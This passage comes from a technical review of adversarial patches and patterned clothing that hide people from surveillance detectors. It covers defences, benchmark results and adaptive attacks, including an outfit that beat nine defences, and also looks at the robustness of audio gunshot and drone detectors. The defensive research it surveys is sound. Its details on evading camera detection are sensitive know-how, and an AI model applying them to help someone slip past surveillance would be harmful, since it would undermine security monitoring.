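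The last two rows are the most relevant to surveillance. In those rows, the 3D scenes were less accurate than the pasted-on patches, overestimating the attack by 15 to 17 points, while the patches underestimated it by 11 to 12. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small reconstruction errors matter more when the object fills fewer pixels, and they use mainly close and medium distances in the rest of the study.

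In the photographs, the effect of angle also depended on distance. At angles above 45 degrees, the printed patches almost never worked within a metre but worked 67% of the time at 1 to 3 metres. Moving back seems unlikely to help a patch this much. Each row of the table may consist mostly of photographs of a different object, in which case the table partly compares, say, a road sign with a book.

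Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 scenes of single objects and 28 street scenes with traffic signs, rendering nearly 2,500 views of each. Attacks meant to produce a chosen label often failed when the camera moved away from the original view. Attacks meant only to make a detector miss the object worked over a wider range, but also weakened as the angle or distance changed. Tilting the camera sideways made little difference, because the patch kept its size and shape. In the street scenes, the range of working camera positions was lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. Moving the camera one way might give a better view of the patch, while moving it the other way made the patch narrower or pushed it towards the edge of the picture.

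The angles and distances at which a patch worked also depended on the detector. YOLOv8 and the transformer RT-DETR responded differently to the same changes of view, so two systems that both miss an object in one photograph may disagree after a small change of view. Larger patches worked better overall but still failed at some angles and distances. A defender could therefore add a second camera at a different angle, since a flat patch that faces one camera will often be at a poor angle to the other.

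The researchers also used AdvScene to compare the usual techniques for making patches more robust. Patches optimised for a single view had almost no envelope beyond it. Averaging over many simulated changes of angle, size and perspective widened the envelope considerably, but after a certain point more variation brought no consistent gain. Averaging over blur, noise and image compression alone had almost no effect. Penalties for unprintable colours also had little effect, and penalties for abrupt changes of colour helped only slightly. So the shape of the patch in the image seems to matter more than its exact colours, at least in renders, which do not reproduce every fault of a real printer.

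These results apply to fixed, flat patches in scenes where little else moves. Yuan and Zhang checked their renders against photographs only for an image classifier, so the envelopes for detectors rest on the assumption that the renders are equally faithful for detectors. They also left out changes in lighting, weather and motion blur. Clothing is a harder case because it bends with the body and can show a new part of the pattern as the wearer turns. An outfit like AdvTiles probably works over a much wider range of angles than a flat patch, but it still loses much of its effect as the distance grows.

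## Benchmarks of defences, and attacks designed to beat them

Most of the camera detectors in these experiments had no protection. A defender can retrain a detector on attacked images, but many researchers prefer to use an add-on that removes the attack's influence while the system is running. This avoids retraining, and the same add-on can often work with several detectors.

### Removing a patch's influence

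The most direct method finds the patch and paints over it. A defence called SAC uses a second model, trained on images with known patches, to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. It then expands the marked area into a complete shape and blanks it out. SAC can fail on patches unlike its training examples. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) describes natural-looking patches from an image generator that got past SAC, possibly because SAC had learned from patches that look like coloured noise.

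Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, designed a defence that needs no example patches. It relies on two clues, the first being that a patch has little to do with its surroundings. For two neighbouring windows of the image, A and B, the software calculates their mutual information:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the pixel values in A, and H(A|B) is the uncertainty that remains once B is known. The difference between them grows as the windows have more in common. The second clue is image quality. PAD compresses the picture again at several settings, and a patch that came from a different source changes by a different amount from the rest. This clue is probably weaker for a printed patch, because the camera records and compresses it together with its surroundings. PAD combines the two clues into a map of suspicious areas, uses a general-purpose model to outline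 everything in the picture, and paints black any outlined region that falls mostly within a suspicious area.

Smoothing methods rely on a patch having unusually busy texture. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ and tones down the areas with the largest differences. Jedi, a related method, measures how unpredictable the pixels are within a sliding window and fills in the most unpredictable areas. Foliage or brickwork can also look busy, and patch designers often penalise abrupt colour changes anyway, which makes their patches smoother.

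Another group of defences compares the image with a model's reconstruction of it. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents NutNet, which cuts a 416-by-416-pixel image into 1,024 blocks. A tiny model then compresses and rebuilds each block. The researchers trained this model to rebuild pieces of ordinary photographs accurately, and to turn blocks containing pasted noise into different noise. Without the second task, the model would have learned to copy any input.

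NutNet then makes two masks. One marks every block whose average reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, and the other marks individual pixels that changed a lot. The software blanks only the pixels marked in both, which spares stray pixels in harmless blocks and follows the patch's outline more closely than square blocks could. In the researchers' tests, NutNet added about 8% to the detector's running time.

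*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) replaces suspicious areas of an image instead of blanking them. It lays a checkerboard over the image and has an image generator fill in the white squares using the black ones as context, then does the reverse, which produces a complete substitute image. It then sorts the pixels into two groups by how much the substitute differs from the original, and replaces the group with the larger differences. Because it always forms two groups, it replaces part of every image, including images without a patch.

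Defences can also work inside the detector. A convolutional model represents each area of an image as a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* that patches usually produce vectors with a very large norm, or length. Their method, FNC, caps that length so that a small area cannot dominate the result.

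Some defences only warn of an attack. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), the software inserts a fragile "canary" pattern into the image, which the detector should recognise as an object. If the detector misses it, the software treats the image as attacked. This doesn't recover a hidden person, but a prompt to check the camera may be enough at a guarded site.

### Defences with a guarantee

All these defences are empirical, meaning the evidence for them comes from the attacks researchers happened to try. A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed.

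*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) does this by running an ordinary detector many times on partly hidden images. The software draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the picture. For each line, it blanks one side and searches the other, then swaps them. If a patch lies entirely on one side of a line and enough of the person is on the other, one of these partial images shows the person without the patch, so the patch's pattern makes no difference there. The software then merges the boxes found in the partial images with those from the full image.

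The researchers certify an object in a test photograph by choosing a patch size and checking every permitted position. If each position leaves at least one patch-free half-image with a suitable box, no pattern of that size can hide the object, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. For a square patch covering 1% of the image, they could certify 35% to 71% of objects when the patch had to stay far from the object, but only 12% to 27% when it could lie on the object, as a pattern on clothing does. The detector may still find many of the uncertified objects under a real attack.

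The guarantee also assumes a single patch, and a box counts as a detection even if it covers only a small part of the object. It applies only to hiding attacks. When Lin and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker against a false-alarm patch that imitated a stop sign, the defence raised YOLOv3's average precision in detecting the non-existent sign from 81% to 99%. Searching so many half-images probably gives a false object more chances to be detected.

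DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence, raises an alert when it finds signs of an object that the detector has not reported. Xiang and colleagues measured false alerts on 1.4% to 5.2% of unattacked images. At one image a second, a rate of 1.4% would mean about 1,200 false alerts a day. A fixed camera's rate could be far lower or higher, because it records much the same scene all day.

Certified methods are still developing. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation required but leaves patches of unknown size to future work. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends guaranteed attack warnings to some images that the model gets wrong even without a patch.

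### Eleven defences under the same attacks

People who design a defence usually test it themselves, using attacks and settings they choose. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* introduced a common test in 2025, the Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE). The researchers used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, then pasted them into photographs to produce 94,000 images. They designed each patch with full knowledge of the detector it would attack. They compared 11 defences, nine empirical and two certified, none of which were their own.

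The table shows, for each of the nine empirical defences, how well the detectors found attacked people. The worst case is the lowest result for any pairing of attack and detector.

| Defence | Approach | Average AP | Worst-case AP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – | – |
| NutNet | Reconstruction | 76.5% | 55.8% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | Finding patches | 76.1% | 41.0% | about 30 s |
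| NAPGuard | Finding patches | 75.9% | 46.9% | 0.5 s |
| LGS | Smoothing | 71.6% | 29.6% | 0.8 s |
| Ad-YOLO | Finding patches | 63.1% | 26.6% | 0.06 s |
| SAC | Finding patches | 60.9% | 20.6% | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | Busy texture | 58.9% | 19.0% | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | Internal features | 56.7% | 6.4% | 0.4 s |
| DIFFender | Reconstruction | 56.2% | 12.0% | 12 s |

The top three defences are within 0.6 points of one another on average, so worst-case performance and running time are better guides to which is useful. PAD takes 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video on ordinary equipment. NutNet is fast and has by far the best worst case, but it had the highest average on only four of the 11 detectors, while NAPGuard led on five. On YOLOv7, NutNet reduced average precision from 65.1% to 63.7%, so an operator would need to test it on the detector in use.

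The ranking also depends on the choice of attacks. Ma and colleagues compared several of the same defences using three attacks and three detectors. PAD scored 87%, Jedi 83% and NutNet 81%, against 69% with no defence. Jedi, which was near the bottom of the earlier ranking, therefore placed above NutNet. Ma and colleagues' own defence, DISPATCH, came first with 89%, and Lin and colleagues' own defence, NutNet, had likewise done best overall in their paper.

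The APDE researchers tested the certified defences separately, within the limits that the proofs assume. With one patch per image on YOLOv3, average precision was 69% with ObjectSeeker, 87% with NutNet and 32% with no defence. ObjectSeeker gave less protection than NutNet against this attack, but its proof also covers attacks that nobody has tried. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, where most images contained several patches, ObjectSeeker did worse than no defence.

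### Why finding the patch is not enough

NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other defence in the benchmark. NutNet was average at this, but attacks succeeded least often against it. The researchers measured location accuracy by *intersection over union*, which is the area shared by the mask and the real patch divided by the total area they cover together. Against patches made with Thys and colleagues' 2019 method, NAPGuard scored 65% and NutNet 21%, but average precision for detecting people was almost the same, at 74% and 72%. Against a repeating texture designed for clothing, NAPGuard located the pattern slightly better, but NutNet's average precision was 12 points higher.

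The measure treats all pixels alike, although some affect the detector more than others. A mask that misses half the patch can still stop the attack, because blanking part of the pattern may be enough to disrupt it. Masking the whole patch and much of the body can leave the detector with too little of the person to recognise.

Even a defence that masks the patch perfectly leaves part of the person hidden. Lin and colleagues replaced patches with plain grey squares to measure how well the detector could do if a defence removed the pattern completely. YOLOv2's average precision without any patch was 85%.

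| Patch side, as a share of the diagonal of the person's box | No defence | NutNet | Grey square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 76% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 66% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 34% | 33% |

NutNet almost matched the grey square at every size. At 0.4 this was of limited value, because a square that size is about as wide as a standing person and covers roughly two-fifths of the box. The APDE researchers found the same pattern across defences, which located larger patches more easily but did less to preserve the detection of people.

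The defences helped little against two types of natural-looking patch made with image generators. SAC changed average precision by at most 0.2 points, and NutNet raised it by only 7 and 10 points. But these patches were also much weaker attacks. Without any defence, average precision was 73% and 71%, compared with 34% for the 2019 method. With NutNet running, people were still easier to detect behind the natural-looking patches (about 81%) than behind the 2019 ones (72%). An attacker who chose a patch only because it evades defences could therefore be easier to detect.

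The APDE researchers found little difference in fine, high-contrast detail between natural-looking and noisy patches, although earlier researchers had often explained the evasion by a lack of such detail in the natural-looking ones. The two kinds did differ statistically, so a defence trained on noisy patches would be unlikely to recognise natural-looking ones. Retraining three of the defences on the benchmark's more varied patches improved their results, which fits this explanation.

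### Printed patches and false alarms

The benchmark's physical test used 30 printed patches and 540 phone-camera frames, taken at different distances, viewing angles and light levels. Attacks weakened with distance. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead, and better in brighter light. Each patch appeared in only 18 frames, which covered a fraction of the possible combinations of distance, angle and light, so the results are better for comparing conditions overall than for judging any one patch.

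Defences that did well on digital images generally did well on the photographs too. PAD was the exception. It fell behind many of the others because it often mistook people for patches. A printed patch gives PAD weaker clues about image quality, which may partly explain this, but the researchers did not test it.

Ma and colleagues attached a printed patch about 30 centimetres wide to one person and tested 600 video frames. Without a defence, YOLOv3 missed the person in 80% to 100% of frames, depending on the setting. It missed the person in 23% to 27% of frames with NutNet, 21% to 40% with PAD and 17% to 26% with DISPATCH. They counted any detection with a confidence below 0.9 as a miss, so a system with a lower, more usual threshold would probably have missed the person less often in every condition.

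They also tested false-alarm patches, using 873 photographs of printed patches from the existing APRICOT collection. When any false object counted as a success, the patches succeeded 42% of the time without a defence and about 25% with NutNet or DISPATCH. When only the designer's chosen object counted, they succeeded just 8% of the time, even without a defence. This is more physical evidence for false-alarm patches than the failed test on the Jeep's roof, but it gives little support to the idea that an attacker could make a camera report a chosen object, such as a gun.

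In the examples that Ma and colleagues show, PAD found the false-alarm patches and painted black shapes over them, but some detectors then reported the black shapes as objects. If a plain black shape can trigger a detection, some of the original false alarms may have come from the board itself rather than the pattern on it. Photographs with blank boards would settle this, but Ma and colleagues report none.

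### Designing a patch around the defence

Lin and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on NutNet by searching for a patch p that solves

minimise over p: L(p) + α·R(p)

L is the usual objective for hiding the person. R is the difference between the patched image and NutNet's reconstruction, so a low R lets the patch avoid being masked. The weight α sets how much R counts.

The two aims conflicted because, at almost every step of the search, a change that hid the person better also made the patch harder to reconstruct. Patches escaped NutNet only with a large α, which also removed much of their effect on the detector. On YOLOv3, the best adaptive patch lowered average precision under NutNet from 84% to 77%. On YOLOv2 and YOLOv4, the adaptive patches did worse than ordinary ones.

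Ma and colleagues used a similar formula against DISPATCH, and none of their adaptive patches did noticeably better than the ordinary version. This is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear, because an attacker who knows the defence can always use an ordinary patch. An adaptive attack that does worse than an ordinary patch has failed to use the extra knowledge, and a different formula might use it better. Lin and colleagues note that an attacker cannot calculate directly through the step that creates NutNet's masks, but attackers can often replace such a step with a smooth approximation.

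APDE reached a less optimistic conclusion, that adaptive attacks can get past many existing defences. SAC was easy to defeat, and a smoother patch defeated LGS. PAD, Jedi and Zmask held up relatively well, and DIFFender was less affected than NutNet.

The reasons differ, and some look more durable than others. PAD's large, complicated model and DIFFender's random steps make it hard to calculate how to improve a patch, but a better search method could remove that obstacle. Jedi targets unpredictable texture and Zmask targets unusually strong internal responses, properties that seem to make patches effective. A patch without them may escape the defence but will also affect the detector less. This seems a sounder basis for a defence, but Jedi and Zmask were among the weakest in the benchmark even before anyone adapted the attack.

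### One outfit against nine defences

The benchmark's patches covered a limited part of the body. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested larger patterns, beginning with feature clipping (FNC) on Faster R-CNN. At the usual patch size, average precision was 37% without FNC and at least 53% with it, even under adaptive attack. When the patch was one and a half times as wide, an adaptive patch removed FNC's advantage entirely. With ordinary patches of that size, average precision stayed above 60%. The researchers write that simply enlarging a patch can defeat defences, but in this experiment the attacker also had to design the patch to beat FNC.

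A large board is awkward to carry, so they switched to a patterned shirt and trousers. They designed the pattern on a 3D model of a person, shifting it slightly at each step to allow for different bodies and imperfect tailoring. One outfit targeted undefended Faster R-CNN. Another targeted three versions of the model together: undefended, with FNC, and adversarially trained. Two people wore the printed clothes and turned on the spot about four metres from a camera. The table shows how often the detector missed them.

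| Defence | Outfit designed on the undefended model | Outfit designed on three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
| IDBD (busy texture) | 25% | 70% |
| UDF (protective frame around the image) | 73% | 81% |
| LGS | 28% | 83% |
| Jedi | 79% | 88% |
| APE (internal features) | 92% | 95% |
| SAC | 96% | 96% |
| NAPGuard | 96% | 96% |
| FNC | 95% | 98% |

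Adversarial training, IDBD and LGS gave substantial protection against the first outfit and much less against the second. The attacker had not designed the second outfit against IDBD or LGS, so keeping the choice of defence secret would not have prevented the drop in protection for either. SAC and NAPGuard, both trained to find patches, did not change any outfit's success rate at all, which suggests that they hardly ever detected the clothing as an attack.

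SAC could also make detection worse when nobody was attacking. In digital tests with random patterns on the clothes, it lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision from 89% to 48%, presumably by blanking harmless clothing. Without SAC, the model's average precision was 89% with the random patterns but almost zero with the optimised clothing, so the design of the pattern matters.

The percentages from the physical tests match fractions of 128 images, so the second outfit beat the undefended model in 123 images and the adversarially trained one in 83. All 128 images show the same two people, both in their twenties and between 178 and 188 centimetres tall. Neighbouring video frames are also much alike, so the images carry less information than 128 separate trials would. The results show that one outfit can defeat many defences, but they are a poor basis for predicting how often it would work on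 other people or in other places.

The second outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence when viewed from directly in front. Most defences did best from the side, where less of the pattern is visible. The success rate generally fell as the wearer moved away, but it stayed above 20% for every defence at all the distances tested. It did not fall against the adversarially trained model, probably because that model was worse at detecting small figures.

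Zhang and colleagues did not test PAD or NutNet, the two defences with the highest averages in the APDE benchmark. NutNet needs no examples of patches, so it might recognise the clothing where SAC and NAPGuard did not. But if it blanked the whole outfit, the detector would have little left except the head, hands and feet, and the grey-square results suggest that this would often not be enough.

The adversarially trained model's failure against the second outfit is weak evidence of how well training on patches would work, which is the approach Li (2025) takes in *PBCAT*. The model had learned from images with faint noise, in which no colour value changed by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. People would hardly notice such a change, whereas printed clothing can replace every colour on the body from neck to ankle. The model still reduced the first outfit's success rate to 5%, even though nothing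 in its training resembled patterned clothes.

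## Experiments on varied and simulated training data

Training can protect a detector against attacks that were not in its training data, as the first patterned outfit showed. Developers often hope "diverse" training data will do the same, a term that can mean four different things.

The simplest way to vary training data is to add more ordinary recordings, such as gunshots from other guns, streets and microphones. *Pretraining* does this on a large scale. A model first learns from a huge general collection, then from a smaller one for its actual task. Augmentation takes little effort, but it only makes altered copies of examples already in the data. Simulated scenes come from graphics software or an image generator, so the developer can choose the weather and camera position. Developers find adversarial examples by searching for inputs the model currently gets wrong, so these examples change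 as the model learns.

Ordinary, augmented and simulated data vary in whatever ways the developer thinks of. An adversarial search can find weaknesses that no developer would think of, but only weaknesses to the kinds of change it is allowed to make.

### Adversarial training as a minimax problem

The usual formula for adversarial training, which Li also starts from, is

minimise over θ: E[max over δ: L(f(x + δ), y)]

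Here x is a training image or recording, y is its correct label, and f is the model, whose internal settings are θ. The attacker's change, δ, must stay within a fixed limit, such as a maximum change to any colour value. L, the loss, measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E averages over the training data. The inner maximum is a search for the most harmful change, and the outer minimum is a search for the settings that keep the resulting loss low, so this is called a *minimax* problem.

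Suppose one version of a model has a loss of 0.1 on unaltered images and 2.0 under the worst allowed attack, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training would select the first version and adversarial training the second. This is why adversarial training often reduces accuracy on unaltered data.

Software can only approximate the worst change. It uses the same kind of white-box search that produces adversarial patches, but adjusts the whole image and trims any change that exceeds the limit. After several rounds, it trains the model on the altered image with the correct label. Each round takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten rounds takes roughly eleven times as much. If the search is too weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks. Even a perfect search would not guarantee resistance to changes beyond the limit.

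Adversarial training may also need more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple case with two classes. Each example consists of many measurements, and each measurement gives a faint, noisy clue to the class. One training example can be enough for accurate classification because the clues from thousands of measurements add up. But a model trained on one example also learns that example's noise, and an attacker who shifts every measurement slightly can exploit all the resulting small errors at once.

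More examples average out the errors. Whatever the learning method, the number of examples needed for robust classification grows at least as fast as the square root of d, the number of measurements, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For 10,000 measurements the square root is 100, but this describes the rate of growth, not how many examples are needed.

The result doesn't hold for all data. In a second case, where every value is either black or white, a model can be robust after training on one example if it first rounds altered values back to black or white. Real images and sounds match neither case exactly, so a developer can't use the theorem to work out how many gunshots to record. The theorem also assumes that examples are independent, so ten altered copies of one recording don't count as ten examples.

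### When test data are too familiar

A model can score well on new clips simply because they resemble its training clips. Shulman (2026), in *EchoHawk*, measured this effect in a public collection of drone sounds, where 1,332 drone files came from only 257 continuous recordings. If pieces of one recording end up in both the training and test data, a model can learn to recognise that recording's background noise or microphone.

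Shulman divided the data into training and test sets in two ways. The first kept each file whole, while the stricter second way also kept together all files from the same recording and all harmless clips from the same source or speaker. With thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms, the stricter division reduced the share of drones detected by a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, from 93.7% to 87.5%, so its misses roughly doubled. A convolutional model's detection rate fell only from 97.9% to 96.8%, well within the uncertainty of the estimate. Even the stricter test was fairly easy, because the harmless sounds were everyday noises and speech, with few of the engine sounds that a detector might confuse with a drone.

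The same problem arises with attacks. A test photograph can be new to the detector even though the patch on it was in the training data. To measure protection against new attacks, researchers have to leave some patches or attack methods out of training entirely.

### Retraining on noisy sound

dos Santos and Nilizadeh left out no type of noise when they retrained their gunshot and glass classifiers. They call the method adversarial training, but it is closer to augmentation, because nobody optimised the noise against the models. For background noise, they mixed traffic or conversation into all 1,000 target clips in the training set. For white noise, they used ten levels from 0.0005 to 0.5.

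They also tried *denoising*, which cleans the sound before it reaches the classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged. Their software estimates the noise level in each frequency band and turns down whatever falls below it. It makes this estimate from the recording itself because a defender can't know the attacker's noise in advance. The table compares accuracy on the same test clips.

| Noise | Target sound | No defence | Retrained | Denoised |
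|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Gunshot | 92% | 100% | 94% |
| Background | Glass | 71% | 100% | 74% |
| White, level 0.05 | Gunshot | 59% | 99.7% | 62% |
| White, level 0.05 | Glass | 93% | 100% | 57% |
| White, level 0.5 | Gunshot | 50% | 99.7% | 57% |
| White, level 0.5 | Glass | 61% | 100% | 98% |

Denoising barely helped the gunshot classifier. A gunshot's fading echoes are faint and spread over many frequencies, so the software may have removed them along with the noise. For glass, denoising worked well against loud white noise but seriously hurt performance at level 0.05, which the paper doesn't explain.

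The retraining results look almost perfect, but they may not show that the classifiers learned to detect gunshots in noise. In the background-noise experiment, every target clip contained added noise and no harmless clip did, in both training and testing. A classifier could score 100% by treating the noise as the sign of a gunshot. For white noise, the paper gives two different counts of noisy training clips, so it is unclear whether noise was also added to the harmless clips.

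The retrained gunshot classifier's accuracy at different noise levels fits this explanation. It was 98% accurate with the faintest white noise and 99.7% accurate with the loudest, a difference of only about five clips. But a classifier that relied on the shot should do worse as noise drowns it out.

A classifier with this flaw might report gunfire whenever traffic got loud, so a defence against hiding gunfire would have made false-alarm attacks much easier. Adding the same noise to harmless clips would show whether the classifier had this flaw. The researchers also tested each retrained model only on the type of noise it was trained on, and an attacker could use a different type.

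### Recognising patches that were not in the training data

In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) measured how much familiarity with a patch matters for detecting it. They built programs that decide only whether an image contains a patch, which could run alongside a detector and warn of an attack. They pasted ten existing patches onto photographs from two public collections, COCO and ImageNet. A large pretrained network then reduced each image to a list of features, and a simpler classifier sorted the lists into clean and attacked.

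When the same patch appeared in training and testing, the best program was about 99% accurate on both COCO and ImageNet. When the researchers trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best average accuracy was 80% on COCO and 77% on ImageNet. The program that did best on familiar patches was not the one that did best on new ones, so a developer who tested only familiar patches would have chosen the wrong program.

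Accuracy also depended on which patch the program had learned from, with averages on new patches ranging from 73% to 86% on COCO. Standard augmentation made little difference. With one of the better training patches, accuracy on new patches was 85% without augmentation and between 83% and 86% with three different kinds.

Kumar and Agarwal also report that adding random noise in training reduced accuracy from 85% to 80%, but the first figure appears to come from clean test images and the second from noisy ones. The program also scored 80% on noisy images when trained without added noise, so the training noise probably made no difference.

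These results could understate how well a real defence would work, because a defender would train on many patches instead of one. They could also overstate it, because all ten patches came from the same collection, whose designers had optimised them against the same three image classifiers, so even the "unseen" patches were closely related to the training patch.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* describes a more varied test. The researchers retrained three patch-finding defences on images from their APDE benchmark, leaving out two attack methods, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt. The table gives average precision for detecting people before and after retraining. The second column averages the published results for five attacks in the training data.

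| Defence | Five familiar attacks | AdvCloak, left out | AdvTshirt, left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61% → 74% | 4% → 71% | 34% → 64% |
| Ad-YOLO | 68% → 74% | 18% → 22% | 8% → 38% |
| NAPGuard | 76% → 86% | 52% → 73% | 50% → 71% |

The researchers report an average improvement of 15.09 points across all 21 pairings of a defence with an attack. The average gain was 9.6 points for familiar attacks and 28.7 for those left out of the retraining. The defences still did worse on the left-out attacks, with an average precision of only 57% after retraining, compared with 78% on the familiar ones. They had started from much lower scores on the left-out attacks, and SAC's 67-point rise against AdvCloak supplied about a fifth of the total gain across all pairings.

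Training on varied patches therefore also helps somewhat against new ones, but unevenly. Ad-YOLO hardly improved against AdvCloak, while SAC went from useless to fairly good. Like the training attacks, both left-out attacks were patches optimised to hide people. The results don't cover patterns over a whole outfit, against which SAC and NAPGuard failed completely in the clothing experiment.

The familiar attacks probably closely resembled the training examples. The benchmark assigns 60% of its images to training. It has about 1,000 images for each of its 94 patches, so the training share equals the images from 56.4 patches. Since that isn't a whole number, at least one patch must have images both inside and outside the training set.

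### Training the detector on combined attacks

PBCAT, the method Li describes, trains the detector itself. For about half the objects in each training image, the software marks out a square at a random position near the centre of the object's box. The square's sides are about 28% as long as the box's diagonal. The software divides the square into 64 smaller ones, finds the half that affect the loss most, and changes their colour values by up to 64 on a scale of 0 to 255. It also adds faint noise to the whole image, changing each colour value by at most 4. The random position stops the detector from learning to locate objects by the altered squares.

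Covering more of the body during training made the detector less robust, even to adversarial clothing. In a simpler version of the method, doubling the side of the square training patch reduced average precision from 78% to 63% under a patch attack and from 51% to 25% under a clothing attack. Faint noise can cover the whole person without hiding them, but Li suggests that large patches destroy so much of the object that the detector has too little left to learn from.

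The table shows results for the Faster R-CNN detector. The patch attack is the one Thys and colleagues introduced in 2019. AdvTexture covers clothing with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT resembles ordinary camouflage.

| Training | Unaltered images | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Square patches only | – | 35% | 2% | 1% |
| Faint noise only | 96% | 56% | 31% | 40% |
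| Faint noise and square patches | – | 73% | 25% | 20% |
| PBCAT | 95% | 78% | 60% | 56% |

Training on square patches alone gave no protection, even against patches. Compared with training on faint noise alone, adding patches helped against the patch attack but made the detector more vulnerable to both clothing patterns, so training on more kinds of attack doesn't automatically give broader protection. The noise-only model came from an earlier study with a similar training method, so this comparison is not perfectly controlled.

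Selecting the most vulnerable small squares made a large difference. When the software instead chose half of the squares at random, average precision was 59% against the patch, 14% against AdvTexture and 47% against AdvCaT.

Training on faint noise may help a detector resist patterned clothing by making it rely more on shape and less on texture, though Li did not test this explanation. Patterned clothing changes a person's texture but leaves their outline mostly intact. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which adversarial training shifted an image classifier from texture towards shape.

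PBCAT's training data included none of the three test attacks, and the researchers optimised each attack against the finished detector with full knowledge of it. Under the same conditions, the best add-on defence reached 64% against the patch, and none exceeded 6% against either clothing pattern. PBCAT lowered average precision on unaltered images by 0.8 points.

This was mainly a digital test. The physical test used four existing videos of people in adversarial clothing, which earlier researchers had made without PBCAT in mind. Li reports that the detector found the wearers in most frames but gives no count. Yuan and Zhang's photographs showed that digital tests can underestimate an attack, although Li argues that they are sufficient because attacks usually weaken in the physical world. The tests on people covered only hiding attacks, so they don't show how PBCAT affects false alarms at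 an operator's chosen threshold.

The protection also depended on the detector. With PBCAT, the detector FCOS reached 55% against AdvTexture but only 26% against AdvCaT, while the transformer DN-DETR reached 17% against AdvTexture and 57% against AdvCaT. Li did not test any YOLO model, although many attacks on surveillance target that family. PBCAT starts from a network already adversarially trained on a large image collection, and no such network was available for YOLO.

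| Training data | Attacks left out of training | Cost on clean data | Adaptive attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy audio | None of a new type | Not measured | No |
| One patch at a time | Nine related patches | Not given separately | No |
| Varied APDE patches | Two patch methods | Not given | No |
| PBCAT | All three test attacks | 0.8 points of AP | Yes, digitally |

Only PBCAT has shown protection against new attacks by someone who knows the defence. The APDE results support the narrower claim that training on varied patches helps against similar new ones when the attacker does not account for the defence. The noisy-audio results apply only to the kinds of noise in the training data.

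### More varied recordings

Ordinary variety in training data can help a detector work in places where its developers never recorded. Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026), in *Improving Acoustic Drone Detection Generalization Through Pretraining and Data Augmentation*, trained a model to detect, second by second, whether a drone was audible in microphone recordings. Their own recordings included 71 hours with drones and 380 hours without. They used each recording session for either training or testing, never both, which avoids the problem that Shulman describes.

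The researchers trained some versions of the model from scratch and pretrained others on AudioSet, a very large collection of everyday sounds. They then added augmentation step by step, imitating different microphones, mixing in background noise, blanking out some frequencies and shifting the pitch of the drones. The table shows the share of drone clips detected, at a threshold where 1% of background clips from the researchers' own equipment were wrongly detected as drones.

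| Training | Same equipment, new sessions | Other equipment and places |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 86.0% | 70.1% |
| With pretraining | 92.0% | 78.3% |
| Also with imitated microphones | 92.3% | 81.6% |
| With all four kinds of augmentation | 92.1% | 82.5% |

Pretraining accounted for 8.2 of the 12.4 points gained on unfamiliar equipment. Augmentation that imitated microphones added 3.3 points, and the other three kinds together added 0.9, which is less than the typical variation between training runs. On familiar equipment, augmentation made almost no difference. Augmentation seems to help mainly when it imitates a real difference between the training data and the place of use.

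The averages also hide large differences between test sets. On two of the five sets from other places, every version detected more than 98% of drones. On the hardest set, which included sounds from the web, detection rose from 17% to 66%.

The extra sensitivity came with a slightly higher false-alarm rate on a collection of varied everyday sounds: 2.5% with all the augmentation, compared with 1.9% with pretraining alone. The fully augmented model mistook washing machines for drones in 17% of clips, chainsaws in 16% and insects in 14%. These sounds would be obvious decoys, but the researchers tested no attacks. Even a 1% rate would mean about 36 false one-second detections an hour, so a working system would have to combine detections over time before raising an alarm.

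A model that handles unfamiliar microphones may also handle crude noise or a poor loudspeaker better, since both change the sound in similar ways. This experiment gives no reason to expect the same against an optimised attack, because the attacker would search for whatever weaknesses remained. Drones make a steady hum, whereas a gunshot lasts only milliseconds, so the gains may differ in size for gunshots.

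Developers may have little gunshot data. Wang and colleagues trained and validated their gunshot-detection network for wildlife reserves on about 600 gunshot clips, mostly from one type of rifle, the AR-15, and about 4,400 clips of other sounds. They had made four altered copies of each gunshot recording, changing its timing, pitch, speed and volume. If the 600 clips include those copies, only about 120 were original recordings.

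The researchers divided the original recordings between training and validation before making any copies, so no recording appeared in both sets. Their final test used separate audio with 138 gunshots and 140 other events. If the system missed gunshots as often as it mistook other sounds for them, its gunshot-recognition score of 0.70 corresponds to about 85% accuracy, with about 21 errors of each kind.

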